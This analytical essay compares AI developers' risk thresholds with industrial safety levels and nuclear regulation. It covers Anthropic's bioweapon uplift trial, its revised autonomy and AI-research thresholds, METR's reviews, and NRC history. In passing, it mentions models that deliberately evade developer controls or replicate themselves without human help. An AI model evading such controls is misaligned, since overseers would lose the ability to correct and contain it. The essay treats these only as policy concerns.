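Developers can reply, also drawing on Starr, that how much risk people should bear is a value judgement for society to make. No legislature or regulator has set a figure for acceptable risk from AI. A company that announced one would be making that choice for the public while having a financial interest in the answer.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report on a survey of 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, conducted in autumn 2024. The participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit, and that nobody has reliable methods for estimating the risks. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues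 acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

The reply is slightly awkward for Khlaaf and Myers West, because they criticise developers both for deciding how much risk to take and for failing to justify their safety targets. These criticisms are compatible if developers should work to targets that the public has set, but until such targets exist, a developer can't address both.

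The reply is weaker as a defence of saying nothing. A company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk on everybody's behalf, whether or not it names the level. If it published the figure, the choice would still be its own, but other people could object. Similarly, ONR expects British nuclear operators to have their own risk criteria and does not require these to match its limits. Starr's numbers were also a proposal from an industry body, and the NRC history records other proposals from an industry association and a reactor company, but a public regulator made the decision.

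A developer could do the same by publishing its estimate of the risk it is accepting, along with the assumptions behind that estimate, and inviting a government to set a different level. The first number could become the starting point for everyone else, which would favour the company that chose it. A precise figure can also make a value judgement look like a measurement. Participants in a discussion at the AI Action Summit raised this second concern, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

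The participants also discussed whether AI is too new for numerical risk limits. Some pointed out that frontier models keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others answered that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss limits for it. The history in the NRC document mostly supports the second group. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a numerical criterion for reactors in 1967, eight years before anyone published a method for calculating the overall risk of the main commercial type. People can therefore debate an acceptable level of risk before they can measure whether a technology meets it. But American regulators licensed reactors for decades without such a number, relying on cautious assumptions and a legal standard of "adequate protection".

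Copying a number from another industry would not work well. ONR's upper limit of one in 10,000 a year applies to the most exposed person, who might live at the edge of a nuclear site, and most people face a far smaller risk. A catastrophe involving AI could expose nearly everyone. If all 8 billion people faced a risk of one in 10,000, an average of 800,000 would die each year. Even at the lower limit of one in a million, the average would be 8,000. A limit on the probability of large disasters, like ONR's second pair, would be a better model, though somebody would still have to choose the size of disaster it covers and the probability it allows.

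For misuse, developers can also point out that nuclear regulators don't apply these numbers to deliberate attacks. ONR does not use its numerical framework for security, because the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" whose plans are hard to estimate this way. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals for a similar reason. So nuclear practice supports demanding a numerical limit for accidents, such as an agent deleting a company's records, but not for terrorists' use of a chatbot. A model that deliberately evades its developer's controls would fall between the two.

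ONR makes security decisions on a different basis. Its inspectors consider how attractive and vulnerable a target is, what material it holds, how much harm an attack could do, and how serious the current threat is. The government makes the last of these judgements, not the company that runs the plant.

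## Where the threshold numbers come from

In industrial safety, people work out how reliable a part such as a valve has to be from a limit on deaths per year. They write the steps down, which makes the requirement traceable. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish a *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk a society will put up with, from a *risk threshold*, the level of exposure above which somebody must act. They want AI thresholds to start from a tolerance that society has accepted.

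### A limit for a shut-off valve

Suppose a chemical reactor sometimes overheats, and an automatic valve then has to cut off its fuel. The company will tolerate at most one fatal accident from this cause every 100,000 years. Its records show that the reactor overheats dangerously about once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. The engineers estimate a 10% chance of a death if the valve fails when this happens.

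Without the valve, overheating would kill somebody about once every 50 years (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year). That is 2,000 times the tolerable frequency. The valve may therefore fail on at most one in 2,000 of the occasions when the plant needs it, or 5 in 10,000:

*allowed failures per demand = 0.00001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0005*

The international standard IEC 61508 groups such limits into four *safety integrity levels*, and each higher level has stricter rules for design and checking. The levels for devices that rarely have to act are as follows.

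| Safety integrity level | Failures allowed per demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

The valve needs level 3. The engineers have to show that it meets the limit without waiting for 2,000 episodes of overheating. Suppose valves of this type jam unnoticed about once in 1,000 years, and the staff test the valve every year. A jam then goes undiscovered for six months on average, so the valve is out of order 0.0005 of the time, which just meets the limit. Testing it every two years would double this figure, and the valve would no longer qualify.

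Any of these inputs could be wrong, and the 10% may be little more than an educated guess. But a critic can dispute a specific input and see how the limit would change. If the reactor overheated every year, the limit would tighten to one in 10,000, on the border of level 4. If the engineers had overlooked that workers are near the reactor only a tenth of the time, correcting this would relax the limit to one in 200, which is level 2.

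### From an acceptable loss to a test score

The same arithmetic applies to the invented fraudsters, who make 200 attempts a year. Of these, 1% succeed, and each success costs companies $5 million. Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add at most $5 million a year to these losses. That allows three successes a year instead of two, so the success rate can rise from 1% to at most 1.5%, an uplift of 1.5×.

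This threshold assumes that every fraudster has access to the model and that the number of attempts stays the same. Other assumptions give very different thresholds for the same acceptable loss.

| Assumption | Highest success rate allowed with the model |
|---|---|
| Everyone has access | 1.5% |
| 5% have access and make half of all attempts | 2% |
| 5% have access and try as often as the rest | 11% |
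| Everyone has access, and twice as many people try | 0.75% |

In the last case, the model would exceed the limit even if it gave no help, because the extra attempts alone would add $10 million. A developer that publishes a limit on uplift without its assumptions about access and attempts therefore leaves out much of the reasoning behind the limit.

The developer also has to connect the success rate to a test score. Measuring the success rate directly would be impractical, because a trial would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%. A more practical test might have people write plans for the fraud and experts mark them out of 100. The developer would then need evidence about how marks relate to success. If plans scoring 40 succeed 1% of the time and plans scoring 55 succeed 1.5% of the time, the threshold is 55. If the marking is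 accurate only to within five marks, a cautious developer would act at 50.

In this example, an uplift of 1.5× in success corresponds to an uplift of only about 1.4× in marks. The relation could also be much weaker, as with the biologists' virus protocols, which improved with a better model but still contained critical failures. So a limit on one ratio can't simply be applied to the other.

### The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4

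In May 2025, Anthropic published numerical thresholds in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The company wanted to know whether either model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons such as pathogens. A model with that ability would need Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than those on its earlier models.

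Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70× |
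| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53× |

Anthropic had two limits. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Anthropic gave no rule for results between the two.

Opus 4 was below the lower limit of 2.8×, so on a literal reading its risk was acceptable. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the dangerous capability, and it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The limit was one input to that decision. Another was the written judgement of Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model over three days and reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic had set no numerical limit for that exercise.

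#### An upper limit of 125%

Ho and Berg noticed that reaching the upper limit of 5× would have required a score of 125%, five times the control group's 25%. If the scale stopped at 100%, even a perfect plan from every participant would have given an uplift of only 4×, and no model could have reached the limit in this trial. Ho and Berg acknowledged that the scale might go higher, but Anthropic had not stated the scale's range.

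Anthropic also gave the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. If it means a difference of 80 percentage points, the model group would have needed to score 105%, which is also above the maximum possible score. The two forms of the limit agree when the control group scores 20%, since five times 20% and 20% plus 80 points both equal 100%. Anthropic may have expected a control score of about 20% and meant the upper limit to be a perfect score, but this is a guess.

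Whether a result exceeds the lower limit also depends heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's 63% would have been an uplift of almost 2.9×, which is above the limit. That three-point difference is small compared with the ±13 that Anthropic reported.

At the extremes of both error bars, the uplift could be as low as 1.3× (50% divided by 38%) or as high as 6.3× (76% divided by 12%). This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because both averages are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions. If the ±13 is a 95% interval for each group's average, the interval for the uplift is roughly 1.4× to 4.4×. If it is the spread between individual participants, the interval is roughly 1.8× to 3.6×. The 2.8× limit is well inside both intervals, so the trial could not establish which side of it Opus 4 was on. Anthropic's caution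 was sensible given this result, but a limit stated to one decimal place implies more precision than groups of 8–10 people can provide.

#### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

Anthropic attributed the two limits to a "threat analysis". It also said that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates relied on "a probabilistic model". According to the system card, the company estimated how often attackers would complete the whole process with and without an AI model. So it seems to have had much of what it needed to derive the limits.

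Anthropic did not publish the analysis, the model or the grading rubric. It also gave no figure for the acceptable level of risk, although its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that month, promised safeguards to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic said that some thresholds and results were too sensitive to publish, but that it shared its complete assessment with the outside organisations that tested its models.

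Readers can partly reconstruct the missing reasoning from the limit itself. Suppose every potential attacker had access to the model, the number of attempts stayed the same, and uplift in real attacks equalled that in the trial. A limit of 2.8× would then accept an added risk of up to 1.8 times the risk these attackers already posed, whether that existing risk was one in a million a year or one in 1,000.

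Anthropic called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real attacks, but it adopted a similar limit "to be conservative". This is reasonable if a model helps people more with writing a plan than with carrying it out, because the limit then triggers early. Later trials with novices suggest that it does, since models helped far more with tasks on a screen than with work in a laboratory. But without the probabilistic model, nobody outside the company can tell how large the extra margin is.

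### Thresholds that Anthropic replaced

Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times, and its change logs are the best record of why. Its first policy, from September 2023, required a sixfold buffer, meaning the tests had to be demanding enough that a model which passed as safe could be scaled up about sixfold before it became dangerous. Scale was measured in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic planned to test again after each fourfold increase, so a sixfold buffer would last until the next test with some room to spare.

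Anthropic replaced the requirement with informal estimates in October 2024. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which contains the full change log, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the resulting risk was minimal because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly as models grew. The reason for choosing six was easy to follow, but Anthropic could not reliably measure whether a model had a buffer that large.

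The same revision changed the threshold for autonomy, which concerned a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt without human help. Reaching this threshold had automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but does not by itself require them. The company had come to believe that a model with those abilities would not need ASL-3 safeguards. It described the original threshold as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats.

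Anthropic deserves credit for explaining this, and a company that learns its threshold was too low should change it. But relaxing a threshold as models approach it also suits a company that wants to release them. An outsider can tell whether the company was correcting an error or making release easier only by seeing which assumption changed. If the owner of the chemical reactor relaxed the limit on the valve from one in 2,000 to one in 200, an inspector could ask whether the reactor had become more reliable or the company had decided to tolerate more deaths. For the autonomy threshold, Anthropic reported a new conclusion without the numbers needed for this kind of check.

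### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in the same October 2024 revision. It worries that models could speed up the development of better models, and so bring every other danger sooner than expected. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and one for dramatically accelerating progress. By February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, the test for acceleration was whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

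Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first, and said that the clarification did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

The difference is large, though. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because of better algorithms and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, that work has to advance two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where their labour and this computing power matter equally, doubling only the labour multiplies output by the square root of two. Advancing two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as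 much labour. Cotra suggests that about ten times as much may now be necessary, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic would have met the threshold long before that point.

The current policy illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective compute ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, which gives an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

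In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again, this time to address the case where overall progress stays constant or slows but would have been far slower without AI. For example, good ideas might become harder to find, halving the pace of research, while AI doubles it back to its former level. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It wrote that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

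In its present form, a company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
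- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

This is far more precise than the February wording, and most of the added detail concerns how to measure the pace. The policy doesn't explain why the threshold is twice the old pace rather than 1.5 or three times, or how much riskier development becomes when a company crosses it. The July decision also excludes the danger that a company whose research depends on AI for half its progress might struggle to supervise that work, even if the overall pace had not changed.

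#### A factor of 1.97

According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, close enough to the threshold for the details to matter. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

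METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Those two judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. They also show that a factor of two does not correspond to any particular level of risk. Nobody has argued that development is acceptable at 1.97 and unacceptable at 2.03. The valve's limit is a similarly sharp cutoff, but there the engineer can say how many expected deaths per year an extra failure would add.

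Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the company told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers progress that the company observes or expects.

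Allowing for expectations is sensible because faster progress can be measured only after the research that caused it, but it makes the threshold harder to trace. An outsider could in principle check the 1.97 figure against past data, but the November decision depends on forecasts that Anthropic has not published.

### Numbers at other developers

Anthropic attracts most of this criticism partly because it published its numbers. In their mid-2025 review, Ho and Berg found that Anthropic reported its biological tests the most thoroughly, and they specifically mentioned its concrete risk thresholds. It reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's tests of Llama 4 were less comprehensive than OpenAI's. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they tested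 for biological risks.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also contains numbers, both in its definition of severe harm and in its thresholds. One of its Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI did not derive these numbers from a stated level of acceptable risk. Its self-improvement threshold is five times the earlier pace, while Anthropic's is twice. The two companies may be measuring progress differently, and they attach different consequences to crossing the threshold, so the gap doesn't prove that either is wrong. But if both companies published derivations, someone could find out whether they disagree about the danger or only about the measurement.

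Google DeepMind and Meta mostly describe their thresholds in words, such as whether a model gives significant help with a dangerous task. A threshold in words can also be traceable if the developer explains which path to harm it blocks and why a smaller degree of help would be acceptable. It avoids the false precision of 2.8×, but makes it easier to disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

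Companies' thresholds are also difficult to compare because each company runs its own tests. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but they point out that outsiders did not know how o4-mini would have scored in Anthropic's trial. The public therefore could not have used even a perfectly derived limit of 2.8× to assess o4-mini.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests and lists of safeguards. It says in its current policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It acknowledges that people may have very different standards for a good argument. Outsiders now have fewer numbers to check, so the reasoning matters more.

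### Whether a derivation would help attackers

Developers have a serious reason for keeping some of this secret. A rubric for grading plans to acquire a biological weapon lists the steps that matter and what a good answer to each looks like, so it is close to an instruction manual. An attacker could use a breakdown of a model's scores by step to learn where to rely on the model and where to find other help. Ho and Berg accept that this concern is probably valid in part, but doubt that it fully explains the secrecy, because companies also omit details that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores, the methods testers used to bring out a model's best performance, and who carried out the red-teaming. They add that a company might prefer to test or report too little, since a worrying result means more safeguards and delay.

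It helps to consider the parts of a derivation separately.

| Part of the derivation | Would publishing it help an attacker? |
|---|---|
| The acceptable level of risk | No |
| The formula that links the risk to the threshold | Hardly |
| The range of scores, the size of the groups and the meaning of the error bars | No |
| The estimated number of attackers and how often they try | Perhaps, if the estimate reveals intelligence sources |
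| How much each step contributes to the success of an attack | Yes, in the detail that a planner would need |
| The grading rubric and the answers | Yes |

The defence is strong for the last two rows and weak for the first three. Anthropic could have said whether scores were capped at 100% without helping anyone make a weapon. It could also have published the level of risk it considered acceptable and rough ranges for the sensitive inputs. Readers could then have judged whether the 2.8× was roughly right, even if they could not have reproduced it exactly.

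If parts of the derivation are too sensitive to publish, a developer can show all of it to an auditor or regulator, who then publishes a verdict. Anthropic already shared its complete assessment of Claude Opus 4 with its testing partners, so it did not have to hide the reasoning from everyone to keep it confidential. A reviewer could have reported whether the 2.8× limit followed from the probabilistic model, how sensitive it was to the assumptions, and how much risk it implied. The public would benefit most from such a report by someone who was free to say that the limit was badly founded.

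In 2026, METR had access to the private report, found that the public version understated the acceleration, and was able to say so. But METR also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". This concern covers much more than the concern about helping terrorists, since almost anything about how a company makes progress could help a competitor. It may still be a legitimate safety reason if faster competition increases the danger. But it also coincides with the company's commercial interest, which gives outsiders more reason to want a second opinion on each redaction.

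The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewers' access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. The company did neither, and the changes it prompted were minor. Readers can know this only because the review was published, and they would not have known about a veto unless somebody disclosed it.

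Anthropic's current policy sets better terms for outside review in some cases. If a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the company has redacted important information from its risk report, at least one outside reviewer must receive each section with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their view of the reasoning and the redactions. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise. They assess the strength of the analysis, which could include how Anthropic chose a threshold, but the policy doesn't specifically require them to trace a threshold back to an acceptable level of risk.

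A government body can also keep the sensitive details of an evaluation to itself. Anthropic relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's warheads, to evaluate its models for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company doesn't see all of the reasoning. The public can't check that reasoning either, but the agency doesn't sell AI models.

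## What nuclear regulation shows about fixed triggers

Khlaaf and Myers West treat nuclear power as the precedent for deriving safety limits from a level of risk that society has accepted. But American regulators began by checking reactors against a fixed list of accidents, without calculating how likely any of them was, and they licensed reactors this way for decades. About 100 power reactors were running by the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) settled its safety goals in 1986. A capability threshold is also a fixed trigger with no probability attached, so AI developers can cite nuclear regulation as a precedent too. How much this precedent helps them depends on where the nuclear triggers came from and what they missed.

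### The large pipe break

Engineers call this style of regulation *deterministic*. The regulator names the accidents that a plant must withstand, known as *design-basis accidents*, and the builder must show that the safety equipment would keep each one within set limits. The best-known example is a break in the largest pipe of a reactor's cooling system. The analyst must assume that this pipe, which is around 30 inches wide, snaps cleanly and water pours out of both ends, although no commercial water-cooled reactor has ever had such a break.

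Losing the water stops the nuclear chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. The *cladding*, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel, gets hotter until emergency pumps refill the reactor. Hot steam reacts with the zirconium in the cladding, which releases more heat and makes the tubes brittle, so they could shatter when cold water reaches them. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.46, the calculated temperature of the cladding must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, lowered the limit from 2,300°F after long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, because of laboratory tests on oxidised cladding.

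The limit is therefore based on metal cracking in a laboratory. The commission could not derive the limit from an acceptable number of deaths because it had not chosen one.

The calculation also had to be pessimistic. Under the original method, the analyst assumed that:

- the reactor had been running at 2% above its licensed power
- the fuel gave off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate
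- the plant had lost its outside electricity supply, if that made matters worse
- one piece of safety equipment failed, whichever one mattered most.

The last assumption is the *single-failure criterion*. If the worst failure is a diesel generator that doesn't start, the pumps it powers won't run either, so the plant needs a second set of pumps with its own generator. Several failures from one cause count as a single failure, but engineers can easily overlook a shared cause. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables. The fire disabled several safety systems at once because their cables ran close together.

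Regulators also required *defence in depth*. The NRC's definition for new reactors, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, calls for at least two independent layers of protection to compensate for uncertainty, so that safety never depends on a single layer. If the cladding fails and a pipe breaks, the containment building should still hold the radioactive material.

The pessimistic assumptions left a large margin. More realistic calculations later gave peak temperatures often hundreds of degrees lower, and in 1988 the NRC began accepting such calculations if they allowed for uncertainty. The original assumptions were on record, so anyone could see which ones an operator wanted to relax.

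Likelihood did play some part in choosing the accidents. Regulators required protection against accidents they considered "credible" and left out others, such as the reactor vessel suddenly bursting, as too unlikely. They made these judgements without calculating probabilities.

### Farmer, Rasmussen and Three Mile Island

The British engineer F. R. Farmer saw no logical line between credible and incredible accidents, because an incredible accident may be a combination of ordinary faults. In 1967 he instead proposed a numerical criterion for reactors, a curve that set an acceptable frequency for each size of radioactive release and required larger releases to be rarer.

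The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975 was the first full *probabilistic risk assessment* of commercial reactors, which sums the frequency and consequences of many accident sequences. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work on two American plants. The team started from an event such as a leak and drew a tree of what could happen next, depending on factors such as whether the emergency pumps start and the containment holds. They estimated the probability of each branch from failure records for pumps, valves and switches, and from judgements about human error. Multiplying the probabilities along one path gives the frequency of that accident.

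Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a large pipe break at about 1 in 10,000 per year and that of a small one at about 1 in 1,000. If emergency cooling failed in 1% of each, small leaks would melt ten times as many cores as large breaks. The team concluded that small leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to the risk than the large break on which licensing had concentrated. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

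The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites, and critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists thought it presented its numbers with far too much confidence. The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978, Lewis's group called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. But they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

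Ten weeks later, a fault at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania interrupted the flow of water that carried heat away from one of the reactors. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments made the cooling system look too full, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment kept in most of the radioactive material, and doses to people nearby were small.

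Licensing calculations had covered small leaks as well as the large break, but they assumed that emergency cooling would run. The cooling pumps would probably have saved the core if the operators had left them on. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny criticised the industry and its regulator for concentrating on large breaks. Large breaks happen so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, whereas a slow leak gives people time to intervene and make mistakes. The accident was a combination of ordinary faults, of the kind Farmer had described.

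Rasmussen's team had not analysed a plant of that design, but their emphasis on small leaks and human error looked much better afterwards. The study had identified the right problems to examine, even though the NRC had good reason to distrust its overall risk estimate.

### The safety goals of 1986

After the accident, the NRC began to work out how much risk from reactors was acceptable. Its 1986 policy statement defines acceptable risk relative to the risks people already face. For someone living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit for prompt deaths is about 5 in 10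 million per year.

Nobody can observe a risk this small at a power station, so the regulator uses stand-ins that are easier to calculate. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, uses the frequency of core damage to represent cancer deaths and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material to represent prompt deaths. The benchmark for a large early release is one in 100,000 per reactor-year. NRC staff estimated that such a release would give a person living within a mile roughly a 3% chance of dying soon afterwards. Multiplying the two gives 3 in 10 million a year, which is within the goal. A critic who thinks the chance is 10% can calculate that the benchmark should be one in 200,000.

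### Risk-informed regulation

In 1995, the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment to complement its deterministic rules in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, applies this policy to changes that operators want to make at a licensed plant, such as testing a backup pump less often. The operator calculates how much the change would add to the frequency of core damage.

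| Added core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Considers the change, even without a calculated total for the plant |
| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower.

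Suppose a plant has a core-damage frequency of 40 in a million a year, and testing the pump less often would add 3 in a million. The NRC would consider the change. After 20 changes of this size, the total would reach 100 in a million, or one in 10,000, and the NRC would not normally consider another. The guide also provides for tracking the cumulative effect of changes. Like the tests many AI developers use, this one measures marginal risk, but it guards against the slow build-up of risk that can happen when a developer compares each model only with the one before it.

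The NRC calls this approach *risk-informed*. It has rejected a *risk-based* system, in which the calculated number alone would decide the matter. Under the guide, a change must also comply with existing rules and preserve defence in depth and safety margins, and the operator must monitor its effects. The NRC describes the lines between its bands as "intentionally blurry" because the models behind the numbers are approximate. It permits only small increases in risk, partly because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) likewise treats a risk figure as able to support a finding of adequate protection but not to establish it alone.

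The more a decision relies on a risk assessment, the better the assessment has to be. If the change is very small, or if engineers can justify it mostly by traditional arguments, a bounding estimate or a qualitative assessment may be enough. Similarly, a rough estimate of the risk from an AI model could be useful, as long as nobody treats it as precise enough to decide a release by itself.

### The American rule for new reactors

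Companies can now license new reactors under either the NRC's older rules or Part 53 of its regulations, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*, by lawyers at K&L Gates, describes probabilistic assessment as largely complementary under the older rules and central under Part 53.

*Analysis requirements*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires every plant to have a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of them. The company must update it at least every five years. It uses the results to help select the accidents for analysis and to decide which equipment needs the strictest treatment. But it must still analyse design-basis accidents by deterministic methods. In that analysis, the company may rely only on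 equipment it has classed as safety-related and on human actions the rule covers, and it must show conservatively that the plant meets the safety criteria.

Companies now have more systematic ways to choose those accidents. Idaho National Laboratory published a method that uses risk information to choose them for new types of reactor. It defines design-basis events as those with a frequency between one in 100 and one in 10,000 a year. This gives "credible" a numerical meaning, but someone still has to find the events and estimate their frequency.

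Part 53's main criterion for a plant's overall risk does not set a fixed number. Under a separate section of the eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, the applicant proposes "risk performance objectives" that the plant must meet, and the NRC must find them acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice for AI also lets the developer choose and justify its criteria, but a reactor company needs the NRC's agreement before it can operate the plant.

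In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broader overhaul, which it hoped to finish around the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, applicants could propose alternatives to fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose, and operators could use risk calculations to show that some changes don't need prior approval. The NRC presents the calculations as a supplement to the deterministic rules, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, wants to remove "unnecessary conservatism". Better estimates of risk can therefore lead to looser rules as well as stricter ones. AI developers who publish risk estimates may eventually use them to argue for looser rules, which is another reason for independent checks of the assumptions.

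### The case for capability triggers

The early nuclear record gives developers a reasonable argument for fixed triggers. Regulators required reactors to withstand a fixed set of accidents without exceeding fixed limits long before anyone could calculate the chance of a meltdown, and these rules produced backup pumps, emergency generators and containment buildings. An inspector can check a temperature calculation, and two sides can argue about it at a hearing, even if they disagree tenfold about how often pipes break. METR gave a similar reason for if-then commitments, which people can support without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The NRC also disowned the result of the first major attempt to calculate a reactor's overall risk.

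Three Mile Island also offers some support. The accident was not on the licensing list, yet a containment built to withstand a large pipe break kept most of the radioactive material inside. A developer could similarly argue that filters and security measures adopted because of a biological weapons threshold will also prevent some misuse that nobody has listed.

But besides setting a trigger, the early regulators required several layers of protection that would work whatever had started the accident. They could also have refused to license reactors without a risk estimate. The history shows that fixed triggers can be useful before anyone can measure the risk, but not that the risk was acceptable in the meantime.

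### What a design-basis accident contains

Engineers chose the large pipe break by asking what could stop water from cooling the core and then taking an extreme case. They set the temperature limit by studying how the cladding fails. AI developers sometimes start in a similar way when they set capability thresholds. OpenAI requires a causal path from a capability to severe harm, and Anthropic attributed its uplift limits to a threat analysis. The step from that path to a particular level of capability is usually the weak point. The evidence for the 2,200°F temperature limit went through a public hearing, while the probabilistic model connected with Anthropic's 2.8× limit on uplift is still private.

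The margins were also explicit, so a critic of the pipe-break calculation could dispute the extra 2% of power or the extra 20% of heat. Anthropic attempted something similar with the sixfold buffer it later dropped.

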